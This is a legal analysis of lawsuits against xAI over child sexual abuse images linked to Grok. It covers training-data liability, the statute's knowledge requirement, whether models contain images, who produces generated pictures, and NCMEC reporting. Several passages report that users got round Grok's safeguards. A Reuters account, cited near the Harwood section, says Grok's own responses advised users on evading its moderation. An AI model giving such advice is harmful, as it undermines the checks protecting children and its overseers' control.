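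Filtering records could matter almost as much. They might show that xAI checked its data against NCMEC's list and removed the matches it found, which would badly weaken Doe's allegation. They might instead show that xAI never ran the check, or that it found matches and left them in. Emails among the engineers who chose the filters could explain why.

Grok's usage logs could help determine which of the competing explanations for the new images is correct. If the log for a picture includes a user's upload of one of Doe's old images, the upload explains the likeness. That would leave open whether xAI later trained on the upload or on Grok's response to it. If the log contains only a written request and the picture closely copies an old image, that would be strong evidence that Grok was trained on the old image.

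xAI must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. For the training data, that duty began no later than the August suit, and arguably with the January plaintiffs' allegation about filtering. If xAI has since lost electronic records that it should have kept, and no other source can replace them, the judge can order measures to cure the harm to Doe's case. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable to xAI, require a finding that the company intended to deprive her of them.

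## Whether training on abuse images breaks the law

Even if discovery showed that Doe's old images were in Grok's training data, she would still have to prove that xAI broke section 2252A by using them. No US court appears to have decided whether training a model on CSAM is a crime. Her lawyers would have to adapt cases about videotapes and home computers, and the full argument would have four steps:

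1. xAI received each file when it collected it, and possessed the file for as long as it kept it.
2. xAI reproduced the file by copying it for training.
3. xAI did these things knowingly.
4. Doe suffered an injury as a result.

Jane Doe 1 could win without proving reproduction, because receipt and possession are separate crimes and either could support her claim. She does have to prove knowledge, and that is the element on which her claim is most likely to fail.

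### Collecting and copying the files

Section 2252A's ban on receipt covers files that arrive over the internet, so it could cover a crawler's download. Its ban on possession covers books, films, computer disks and "any other material that contains an image of child pornography". In *United States v. Lacy* (1997), the Ninth Circuit applied similar wording to a computer's hard drive. Section 2252A's wording fits a drive that holds a training dataset equally well, even if only one image among billions is illegal.

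Storing the pictures as compressed numerical codes probably wouldn't help xAI. Federal law defines a "visual depiction" to include stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image", and these codes can be converted into images.

Automatic copying can still lead to a conviction if the defendant knows about the copies, as two Ninth Circuit cases from 2006 show. In *United States v. Romm*, the court upheld the conviction of a man whose browser had saved the abuse images he viewed, because he knew about the saved copies and could control them. In *United States v. Kuchinski*, the court refused to count thousands of similar copies against a man who didn't know that his browser kept them. xAI plainly knows that its crawler saves files, so its better argument is that it didn't know what was in them.

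The reproduction claim is much weaker. Section 2252A bans reproducing child pornography only "for distribution", and a developer normally copies training files for its own use. If xAI moved the files between data centers, Doe could argue that it transported them, but that would add little to a possession claim. The March plaintiffs left reproduction out. The opening of their complaint, in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk's xAI sued again* (2026), cites the provisions on receipt and distribution, possession, and altered images.

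### What "knowingly" covers

The leading case on knowledge is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.* (1994). Rubin Gottesman, who owned a video company, sold undercover police 49 tapes of an actress who had been under 18 when she made them, and later shipped eight more to Hawaii. Prosecutors charged him under section 2252, an older statute with similar wording. The Ninth Circuit struck down that statute because it read the text as allowing a seller to be convicted without knowing that a performer was a minor.

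The Supreme Court upheld the statute by rejecting its most natural grammatical reading, in which "knowingly" applied only to verbs such as "receives" and "distributes". Chief Justice Rehnquist thought that reading would lead to absurd results. A shop that returned a customer's developed film without looking at it would be guilty if the film showed abuse, and so might a new tenant who stored the previous tenant's unopened mail. The Court therefore held that a defendant must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the majority had rewritten the statute.

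xAI's position resembles that of the film shop. It knew that its crawler was collecting pictures, but Doe must prove that it also knew some of them showed child abuse. She doesn't have to prove that xAI knew who she was, because the Court required knowledge of the material's content and the performer's age, not of the child's identity.

It is less clear whether xAI must have known about a particular file. The possession ban refers to "material that contains an image", and *Lacy* required the defendant to know that his drive and disks contained such images. Doe could argue that xAI broke the law if it knew the dataset contained some CSAM, and that she is a victim because the dataset included her pictures. xAI could reply that if it knew only about another child's image, only that child was a victim of a crime it committed knowingly.

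xAI could also point out where Doe's reading might lead. In LAION-5B, the public dataset of image links that David Thiel examined, about one entry in 1.8 million was suspected CSAM. At that rate, anyone who copied a billion web images without filtering them would collect about 550 suspected abuse images. If knowing the statistics were enough, search engines and web archives might be committing a crime too. A court would probably want evidence about xAI's own data, such as a hash match or a warning about a website that its crawler had copied.

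### When deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge

A company can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The rule comes from criminal law, but its best-known modern statement is in a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances*. A manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. The Court held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

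Both parts of the willful blindness test concern what the defendant actually thought and did. A company that should have suspected CSAM but never considered it was careless, and one that recognized some risk and went ahead may have been reckless, but neither was willfully blind. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the test could apply to every federal crime that depends on knowledge. The Ninth Circuit already had a similar rule for criminal cases, which it restated in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). The court declined to require prosecutors to prove why a defendant had avoided the truth, which could help Doe if xAI's reason was cost.

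### How to prove what a company knew

Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge. The simplest proof of xAI's knowledge would be a message or incident report in which someone at xAI discussed abuse images in the training data. Testimony from a former engineer could also prove it.

Proving knowledge is harder if no single employee knew enough. For example, one engineer might have known that the crawler had copied a particular website, and a colleague might have known that the site hosted CSAM, but neither told the other. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let a jury add together what different employees knew. The Ninth Circuit has been more cautious about that approach in securities cases, so Doe's case would be safer if one person knew both facts.

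Outside warnings could help show that xAI knew about the image if they reached the right people. X may have received removal notices about Doe from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, but X and xAI were separate companies until xAI bought X in March 2025. Even after that, a notice to X's moderators wouldn't automatically show that the people building Grok's datasets knew about the image.

### Three developers

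A developer that finds a hash match and keeps the file is the most exposed to liability. Even if it didn't know what it was receiving, it would struggle to deny knowing what it possesses. It could argue that a hash match isn't the same as seeing the picture. The Ninth Circuit drew that distinction in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), where Google had reported four email attachments because of hash matches, without anyone there opening them. The court held that police needed a warrant to open the files because they learned more by doing so than they could from the match.

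But *Wilson* was about privacy. An engineer who sees that a file matches a list of known CSAM has good reason to believe the file is illegal, and keeping it without checking looks like willful blindness. The developer has a better defense if software recorded the match and no person read the record, unless someone designed the system that way to keep staff from finding out.

**A developer that chooses not to scan** its training data is the hardest case, and Doe may be accusing xAI of this. The Irish Examiner reports that she alleges xAI ignored industry-standard safeguards against sexual abuse material, which could include scanning training data. Federal law requires online providers to report CSAM they know about but expressly doesn't require them to search for it, so a decision not to scan is not illegal in itself. According to a summary of proposed legislation from Senator Cornyn, many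 companies don't screen their training data because it is so large and screening takes so much computing power.

The reasons for the decision would matter a great deal. If engineers never discussed the problem, Doe probably has evidence only of carelessness. If they warned that the data almost certainly contained CSAM, and a manager canceled the scan so that the company wouldn't have to report what it found, that would be strong evidence of willful blindness. After Thiel published his findings in December 2023, developers could less easily claim that they had never considered the risk, but general awareness of a risk does not meet the Supreme Court's test for willful blindness.

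**A developer that scans and misses the file** should usually win, because hash matching has known limits. Finding and removing other abuse images would show that the developer knew its source contained them, but also that it was trying to find out what the source contained. Doe would need evidence that the scan was a pretense, for example that the company set it to ignore likely matches. If someone later identified the missed file, keeping it after that would be knowing possession.

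### Destroying, reporting and testing

Section 2252A gives a defense to defendants who possessed fewer than three illegal images and acted "promptly and in good faith", either by taking reasonable steps to destroy each one or by reporting the matter to a law enforcement agency and giving it access to the images. They must not have kept the images or shown them to anyone other than the agency.

This defense would rarely help an AI developer. It covers only possession, not receipt, and only fewer than three images, however large the dataset. The statute also describes it as a defense to a "charge", so it may not apply in a civil suit. A developer that finds hundreds of matches and removes them at once therefore has no clear statutory protection for the short time it knowingly had them, though it is hard to imagine a prosecutor or jury punishing it for removing them.

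Online providers have separate protection from most claims over reporting CSAM to NCMEC and preserving the evidence. This protection probably covers xAI's reports about Grok's users. It less clearly covers files from the company's own crawler, because the law defines providers by the communication and storage services they offer to the public.

A bill Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025 would fill part of this gap. It would bar most suits over "detecting, removing, or reporting" child pornography in training data if the developer followed a framework the bill would create. But LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill in a Senate committee in June 2026. Even if Congress passed it, its protection for removing abuse images wouldn't cover a decision to train on them.

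The Senate passed another bill in May 2026, but it would protect cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).

Testing a finished model is riskier than screening data, because a test that produces abuse images can be a crime. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Tech Policy Press in *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that companies face legal risk even when they sincerely want to make their models safer. Arkansas has an exception for such testing, but it doesn't protect anyone from federal law. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved developers and child-safety groups do these tests.

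xAI could cite these risks to explain why it didn't test Grok more thoroughly. They are a poor excuse for not checking files against a hash list, which doesn't involve creating any images and which many internet companies do routinely.

### Whether possession for training injured Doe

xAI could argue that a copy on its servers did Doe no additional harm, because the file was already online. Doe has a good answer, because she can describe an injury that the many people who traded her images didn't cause. If xAI used a record of her abuse to improve a commercial product, her distress at learning this comes from xAI's conduct alone. That makes causation simpler than it was in *Paroline*, the restitution case about widely traded images, though she would still need evidence of that distress.

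### Whether the model contains the images

Developers can delete a dataset after training and keep the model. If the model contains Doe's images, xAI may still possess them. Doe can argue that the model meets the legal definition of a visual depiction, because its numbers are stored data that software can convert into pictures.

Taken literally, that argument covers too much. An image model can make pictures that nobody has ever seen, so it would "contain" illegal images that don't exist yet, even if its developer had trained it only on lawful ones. A more sensible reading would require the stored data to preserve a particular image that someone can recover. This would cover an image that the model had memorized, but not one that only slightly changed its parameters.

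Courts have considered the question mainly in copyright cases. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), a photo agency sued the developer of Stable Diffusion in London. Getty dropped its claim over training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because it didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

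A week after the London ruling, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result in *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025). GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed that ChatGPT could repeat much of the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them, even though the copies were numerical values spread through the model. The judgment was open to appeal.

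The two courts took different views of what a copy is, but their evidence also differed. The German court had evidence that the models could repeat lyrics, while the English judge found that Stable Diffusion stored no pictures. *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024) is closer to Doe's case. Judge William Orrick of the federal court in Northern California allowed artists to pursue a similar theory, but he decided only that they had plausibly alleged that Stable Diffusion contained copies of their work.

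These cases help with the technical question of what a model stores, but they are much less useful on liability. A company can infringe copyright without knowing it, whereas Doe would have to prove that xAI knew Grok had memorized an abuse image. Judges also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and the civil claims rest on the same criminal provisions. Doe would have a strong argument for possession if Grok could reproduce one of her images without a user uploading it, and xAI kept the model unchanged after learning this. She probably wouldn't have a strong argument if Grok had learned from the image but couldn't reproduce it.

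### Whether a court could order xAI to destroy the model

An order to destroy illegal material would clearly cover Doe's old images in a dataset, and it would also cover the model if the model contained them. If the model didn't contain them, Doe would have to argue that xAI should lose the model because the company used illegal material to build it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has obtained several orders of that kind:

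- In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data.
- In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models that it had developed with users' pictures.
- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

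None of these orders required proof that the algorithm contained the original data. They rest on the idea that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use, which applies more strongly to abuse images than to ordinary photographs. The orders are weaker as precedents because Everalbum and WW International settled, Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and didn't contest the case, and the FTC enforces different laws from the ones Doe relies on.

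Before ordering xAI to destroy a model, a federal judge would normally ask whether a less drastic order could protect Jane Doe 1. xAI could argue that her images were a tiny part of the data and that destroying a valuable model would be disproportionate. It could offer to block certain outputs or retrain part of the model instead. Anthropic agreed to a similarly limited remedy in a 2025 copyright settlement, which required it to destroy pirated book files but not its models.

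A judge would have better grounds for ordering xAI to destroy Grok if it had memorized Doe's images and xAI couldn't reliably remove them. The order could cover only the image generator and give xAI time to train a replacement on clean data. Without evidence of memorization, a judge seems unlikely to order destruction.

The government has stronger remedies, including forfeiture. The U.S. Code's *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022) includes criminal and civil forfeiture sections, which can be used to take property involved in committing these crimes. Only the government can use those sections, so they don't help Doe directly.

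### The claim against Stability AI

The March suit could test some of these questions first. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs allege that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that the training data included CSAM. They have much better public evidence about the data's contents than Doe has, because researchers could examine LAION-5B.

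It would be difficult to prove that Stability AI knew LAION-5B contained CSAM, because Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, more than a year before Thiel published his study. Researchers had warned in 2021 that an earlier LAION dataset contained pornography and images of rape, but that warning didn't establish that LAION-5B contained CSAM. Stability AI might also dispute that it received the files, since academic researchers and another company, Runway, helped develop the early versions of the model.

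Stability AI filtered sexual content from the training data for version 2, which proved unpopular. The plaintiffs also say the company then loosened its restrictions to win users back. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority is "categorically wrong". These changes could show that the company knew how to make a safer model, but they don't show that it knowingly possessed CSAM when it trained the first one.

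The three Tennessee teenagers don't claim that pictures of their own abuse were in LAION-5B, so they weren't victims of any crime Stability AI may have committed by possessing the dataset. They cite the abuse images in the training data to help explain why the model was dangerous, which supports their negligence and defective design claims. They could win those claims without a ruling on whether training on CSAM is a crime.

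The suit could still produce a ruling on whether a model contains its training images. The consequences would be larger for Stability AI than for xAI, because Stability AI published its models for anyone to download. If one of them contained a memorized abuse image, Stability AI would have distributed that image with the model, and everyone who downloaded the model would have a copy. The knowledge requirement would protect nearly all of them from liability, but only until they learned what the model contained.

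## Who produces and distributes an image that Grok makes for a user

Responsibility is harder to assign in Doe's claim over Grok's new images than in her training claim. A developer plainly copies its own training files, but when Grok alters a photograph at a user's request, the user and xAI both contribute to the result. xAI holds that only the user is to blame.

A court applying section 2252A has to decide whether xAI itself knowingly did something the statute bans, such as producing, distributing or possessing the picture. xAI and the user could both have committed the same crime with the same picture, so the court doesn't have to choose between them.

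### From the request to the public reply

Suppose a user of X replies to a photograph of a child, tags Grok and asks for a sexually explicit version. Grok complies, and the resulting image meets the federal definition of child pornography.

The user acts first, by choosing the child and writing the request. If the photograph he uses is innocent, no illegal image exists yet, and he has at most attempted a crime. Doe's case may be different, because someone may have given Grok one of the old images of her abuse. If so, that person already possessed child pornography and sent it to xAI by uploading it, and xAI received it.

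xAI's computers do the next part. Software screens the request, the model generates a new picture, and the system stores the file. Federal law defines "producing" to include manufacturing, issuing and publishing, and running the model looks a lot like manufacturing. Subsection (a)(7), the ban on altered images of identifiable minors, covers production only if the producer intends to distribute the picture. A system that sends its finished pictures to other people probably meets that condition. "Reproduce" is a poor fit because the picture is new, although the servers may copy it for delivery.

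Grok's account then posts the picture as a reply. Berger Montague (2026), the law firm behind the January suit, stresses that such images appear on "Grok's official account". X's servers send a copy to everyone who opens the thread. A person can distribute an image without personally handing over each copy. In *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), a man argued that he had only let strangers download abuse images from a shared folder on his computer. Judge Gorsuch, then on the Tenth Circuit, compared him to the owner of a self-service gas station, who distributes gasoline even though the customers work the pumps. The Ninth Circuit also treated file sharing as distribution in *United States v. Budziak* (2012).

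The table sets out which acts each party arguably commits, assuming that it knows what the picture shows.

| Step | User | xAI | Operator of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with a photograph | Attempted production; distribution if the photograph is already CSAM | Receipt, if the photograph is already CSAM | Receipt, if the photograph is already CSAM |
| Generation | Production, by causing it | Production | None |
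| Storage | Possession, if he can retrieve the file | Possession | Possession, if the file is on X's servers |
| Public reply | Distribution, by causing it | Distribution | Distribution |
| Picture stays online | Possession, if he keeps a copy | Possession and distribution, if it controls the post | Possession and distribution |

The words "by causing it" reflect a general federal rule that anyone who willfully causes another to commit a criminal act can be punished as if they had done it themselves, even if the other party is innocent. Prosecutors can therefore convict Grok's users without proving anything about xAI, and those convictions don't determine whether the company is also responsible.

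xAI and X Corp. belong to the same corporate group, but a court won't automatically hold one company responsible for what another in its group does. If Doe has sued only the companies that develop Grok, she can rely on what Grok's account posted. She would have more trouble with a decision by X's moderators to leave a picture up.

### Public replies and private results

The Grok app shows the finished picture only to the user, unless he shares it. xAI has still run the model and stored the file, so Doe could argue production and possession. Distribution is harder to argue. Her lawyers could say that sending a picture to the person who requested it is enough, since it passes from one party to another. xAI could answer that the user made the picture with a rented tool and got his own work back, much as a cloud storage service returns a customer's files. That answer is much weaker when Grok's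 account shows the picture to people who didn't request it.

KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reports that three plaintiffs in the January suit found altered images of themselves on X, while nobody shared the fourth plaintiff's images there. The March plaintiffs mostly describe pictures that users made in private and then traded. Because other people did the trading, these plaintiffs' link to xAI is the work its servers allegedly did to produce the pictures.

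CyberScoop reports that the deepfakes spread on X, so Doe seems to allege public circulation, but it is unclear how the images got there. Grok's account may have posted them, or a user may have made them in the app and posted them to X himself. xAI's logs should show which happened, and whether Doe has a straightforward distribution claim could depend on it.

### The argument that xAI made the picture

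Doe's best comparison is to an illustrator who works on commission. A customer who orders an illegal picture commits a crime, but so does an illustrator who knowingly draws it, even if the idea came from the customer. Grok's user supplies a photograph and a sentence or two, and xAI's model adds the sexual content that makes the picture illegal. The model runs on xAI's computers, under settings xAI's staff chose. This differs from selling someone a photo editor to use at home, because the seller never handles the picture.

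Doe's lawyers say those settings were deliberately lax. According to Hetzscholdt, the complaint cites a published instruction to Grok that certain words for young people don't necessarily refer to a minor. The lawyers also say xAI left the model able to make abusive images and relied on a filter that looked for clear intent in the wording of a request. Oregon makes similar allegations in a consumer-protection suit. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of inadequate testing before release, inadequate filtering of prompts and outputs, and poor monitoring of how users got around restrictions.

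Musk also promoted Grok's image generation. He answered "perfect" to the bikini picture that Grok made of him, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, adds that he praised the growth in X's user numbers during the surge. In sum, the plaintiff's case is that xAI built a tool for sexualizing photographs, advertised it, ran it for each customer and published the results under its own product's name.

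Most of this promotion concerns sexual images in general. An adult can lawfully ask for a bikini picture of himself, and a company can lawfully sell sexual content featuring fictional adults. The promotion shows that xAI wanted Grok to be good at making sexual images, but it is weaker evidence that anyone there wanted such images of children.

### The argument that the user made it

xAI has blamed users since the surge began. In early January, Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, a post reproduced by PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). On 14 January he wrote that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and acts only on users' requests, as Datta (2026) of the Inquisitr quoted him. He also claimed that it would refuse to produce anything illegal.

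The company's statement to Newsweek of 23 November 2026 is longer and less absolute. In it, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said those responsible had been "deliberately violating our Terms of Service and working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It acknowledged that some had succeeded earlier in the year and said it had promptly tightened its protections. It also said its classifiers now "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after".

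xAI's best legal support comes from copyright law. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), television companies sued a cable operator that planned to let customers record programs on its servers. The Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy, because the operator's system carried out the command automatically. The Ninth Circuit also requires more than running an automated system to treat a company as a direct infringer. By the same reasoning, the user who selects a child's photograph and requests a sexual version makes the image. That user is also the only person who knows about the image when it is made.

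Applying this rule to Grok raises two problems. First, the cable company's recorder stored a program that already existed, whereas Grok creates something the user didn't have. Second, a person can infringe copyright without knowing it, so courts needed some way to keep automated services from being liable for every copy their customers made. Section 2252A already limits liability by requiring knowledge, so a judge could accept that xAI produced the picture in the ordinary sense and still dismiss the claim because nobody at the company knew about it.

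The claim that users broke through safeguards is also open to dispute. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX Over Grok AI’s Creation of Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026), a Reuters report, says that investigators in Virginia found Grok's moderation inconsistent and that Grok's responses included advice on getting around it. Reuters had found in February, after the first restrictions, that Grok still made sexualized pictures of people when told that they hadn't consented. xAI's account fits a user who has to disguise his request, but a user who asks openly and gets the image hasn't circumvented a safeguard.

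### The suit against Terry Harwood

On 14 July 2026, the same day the March plaintiffs widened their case, xAI sued one of its users in federal court in Texas. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the 12-page complaint against Terry Harwood, whom police had arrested earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The suit is thought to be the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. By November, xAI was suing at least one other person.

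xAI alleges that Harwood engineered his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and broke terms that forbid undressing real people or sexualizing children. It calls his conduct "a calculated scheme to weaponize Plaintiff's tool" and wants damages and a permanent ban. It also relies on a clause in its terms that makes users cover the company's losses and legal costs from claims over what they generate. If one of Harwood's victims sued xAI, the company would want him to pay.

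Even a complete victory for xAI in Texas wouldn't bind Doe, who isn't a party to that case. The indemnity clause allocates costs between xAI and a user, and can't take away a victim's claim against xAI. xAI can also recover only what the user is able to pay. If a jury awarded $150,000 against xAI and the user had $5,000, xAI would bear nearly all of the award.

xAI's complaint may even help Doe a little. It alleges that Harwood "manipulated Grok to create CSAM", so by July the company was asserting in court that its product had made such material. Six months earlier, Musk had said he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok. Both statements could be true, since xAI may have learned about Harwood later. But Doe's lawyers can use xAI's court filings as evidence against it, and after July the company could hardly say it thought its safeguards would prevent every such image.

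Mike Masnick has long argued that users should answer for what they do on a platform, but in the Techdirt article he objected that the complaint leaves out xAI's part in building and promoting the tool. That is a fair criticism of the complaint as a public account of what happened. A contract claim doesn't need to include xAI's part, though, and Harwood's lawyers can raise it.

### Whether general knowledge is enough

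Doe still has to show that xAI knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the material was sexually explicit and showed a minor. xAI can compare itself to the Supreme Court's example of a film shop that returns a customer's pictures without looking at them.

Her lawyers answer that with a weak filter and a capable model, "some volume of CSAM becomes effectively inevitably generated by the system". This argument has some legal support. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Bailey* (1980) that a person acts knowingly if he is aware that a result is practically certain to follow from his conduct. He doesn't have to know the victim. For example, someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance on its cargo knowingly kills all the passengers.

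The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted 23,338 sexualized images of apparent children in 11 days, or one every 41 seconds. Anyone at xAI who knew that rate would have been practically certain that Grok would post another within the hour. But those images were among about 4.62 million, or roughly one in 200, so the same person would have been right to assume that any single image they hadn't seen probably wasn't one of them.

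The claim depends mainly on which of these counts as knowledge. A carmaker is practically certain that some of its cars will kill pedestrians, but hardly anyone would say it knowingly kills them. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons argued in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that foreseeing harm across many cases is usually less culpable than knowing that one act will harm a particular person. xAI could add that *X-Citement Video*, the leading case on knowledge, concerned what a seller knew about the tapes he sold.

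The carmaker comparison is somewhat too favorable to xAI, because society tolerates some road deaths for the sake of having cars but doesn't tolerate sexual images of children for the sake of having an image generator. Still, a court will probably require more than proof that Grok sometimes made illegal images, because that alone suggests recklessness rather than knowledge.

### Evidence about a particular picture

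Doe may be better able to provide that evidence than the teenagers in the March suit. If a user uploaded one of her old images, xAI could have recognized it by its hash value before Grok altered it. An ordinary school photograph would not have alerted xAI in this way. As with training files, a match that staff ignored would be strong evidence of knowledge, but a failure to check would help Doe only if xAI was deliberately avoiding the truth.

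The classifiers could matter in the same way. If one marked a picture as likely CSAM and the system released it anyway, Doe would ask who set the threshold and what that person understood. A picture that passed the check helps xAI, because staff could reasonably have believed it was lawful. It is unclear from the November statement when xAI began checking every output. If xAI was doing so in January, it has to explain how so many sexualized pictures got through. If it wasn't, Grok's account was publishing unchecked pictures.

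Knowledge is easier to show after a removal request, because the company can't easily deny knowing what a specific picture shows once someone has told it about that picture. Doe's complaint refers to "takedown request efforts", so the dates of those requests and any replies would be valuable evidence. Oregon's Department of Justice says that nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's study were still public at least a week after researchers identified them. That suggests slow removal, but it is evidence of knowledge only if someone had reported those images to X or xAI.

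A claim of willful blindness is stronger for images made after Musk's warning. Early in the surge, employees might have underestimated what users would do. But by the time he issued the warning, Musk, the company's head, at least suspected that people were making illegal content, and xAI still kept image generation open to everyone until about 8 January and to paying users after that. His denial on 14 January doesn't rebut the claim, because he spoke only of his own knowledge and only of naked images. What xAI's safety staff had seen matters more.

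### What xAI's reports to NCMEC show

The company's reports to NCMEC include some of what the staff saw. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who was investigating eight technology companies, xAI (2026) gave totals for 2025 and the first months of 2026. Other figures appear in xAI's later complaint against Harwood and in Oregon's complaint.

| Period | Reports | Reporting company | Where the figure appears |
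|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over 135,000 | xAI | xAI's letter, April 2026 |
| 1 January to 22 April 2026 | Over 127,000 | xAI | xAI's letter, April 2026 |
| 2026, up to mid-July | 73,604 | xAI | Harwood complaint |
| December 2025 | 116,850 | xAI and X Corp. together | Oregon's complaint |
| January 2026 | 220,234 | xAI and X Corp. together | Oregon's complaint |

The figures in the second and third rows can't measure the same thing, since a total for 2026 couldn't decrease from April to July. The Harwood figure may include only one type of report, but xAI hasn't explained the difference. That complaint also says that xAI suspended 52,222 accounts and that its reports led to at least 244 arrests.

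Oregon cites the near doubling of reports between December and January as evidence about Grok. The increase is suggestive, but the totals include X's reports about ordinary posts. They also don't separate reports about pictures Grok made from those about photographs users uploaded or requests Grok refused, and a report about a refused request is evidence that a safeguard worked.

Raw report totals can mislead. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon's AI services made about 1.1 million reports in 2025. When people reviewed them, 99.6% were false alarms and 4,376 were confirmed CSAM. Nobody has published a similar review of xAI's reports.

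The reports show that xAI knew before the surge that offenders were using its services, but not that it knew about an image it failed to catch. A report about a particular user could help Doe more. If xAI reported someone and then let him keep generating images, it would struggle to argue that it didn't expect the later ones. The March plaintiff who alleges about 7,000 images says that xAI sent one tip about her case, in February. Whether the user kept his account after that tip could matter more to her claim than the annual totals.

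Oregon, like the March plaintiffs, says that more than 90% of the 135,000 reports initially lacked information that investigators needed. In its letter, xAI says it has fixed this problem. According to xAI, NCMEC raised the missing details in late 2025, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January, and every report in 2026 contained fuller data. NCMEC told Grassley (2026) that xAI had improved but could do more, and by August it considered the reports significantly better. They now include the prompts behind generated images where relevant.

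The February tip seems inconsistent with xAI's letter. According to Michigan Public, the plaintiff alleges that the company left out the user's IP address, which helps police locate a suspect, and didn't provide it even after several requests. If that is true, the improvements missed at least one serious case. But xAI showed that it suspected a crime by sending the tip, so the missing details bear on how much it cared about helping police catch the offender, not on whether it recognized abuse.

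### Aiding the user's crime

If a court decided that only the user produced the picture, Doe might argue that xAI aided him. She would have to show that the statutes she is suing under allow such a claim. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to assume that a right to sue a wrongdoer includes a right to sue those who helped. Masha's Law doesn't mention people who aid a violation. Doe could reply that criminal law treats a person who aids a crime as having committed it, so an aider has violated section 2252A too.

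She would then face *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a terrorism law that expressly covers aiding. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that an aider must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. Offering everyone the same service and failing to stop some bad users wasn't enough.

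xAI is closer to the wrong than Twitter was. The platforms in *Taamneh* carried the group's messages, and the attack happened elsewhere. Grok allegedly carries out the illegal act itself, at the moment the user asks. But the ruling also required a link to the particular wrong, so Doe would again need evidence that xAI knew about more than the general problem.

The Supreme Court took a still stricter view in *Cox v. Sony*, a March 2026 copyright case. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. The Court held that knowing about the piracy didn't make Cox liable. To be liable, a provider must intend its service to be used for infringement, and a plaintiff can show that intent only by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Justice Sotomayor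 agreed with the result but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily.

*Cox* doesn't govern section 2252A, but xAI would cite it for the idea that a company with many lawful customers isn't responsible for the ones it knows are breaking the law. Grok has many lawful uses, so Doe would have to present "spicy mode" as encouragement to make child pornography, which is hard to argue about a feature xAI marketed for adult content. She would do better to distinguish both cases, because they protect companies that supply a service to someone else who commits the wrong, and her main claim is that xAI committed it.

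### Negligence, defective design and AB 316

The user's guilt is much less of an obstacle to a negligence claim, where the issue is whether xAI took reasonable care. Doe doesn't seem to have pleaded negligence, but the March plaintiffs have, along with defective design. Under California law, a third person's crime doesn't necessarily excuse a company if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. If an image editor needs safeguards because some people will use it to sexualize children, xAI can't avoid liability simply by showing that a user did so.

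The March plaintiffs could use a test from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) for a design claim. Once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Rival products would be useful evidence. Michigan Public reports that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused a simple request to put a woman in a bikini when NPR tested them in July. California also lets injured bystanders sue, which matters because the child in the picture usually isn't the person using Grok.

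Assembly Bill 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and defendants can still dispute causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and how much others were at fault.

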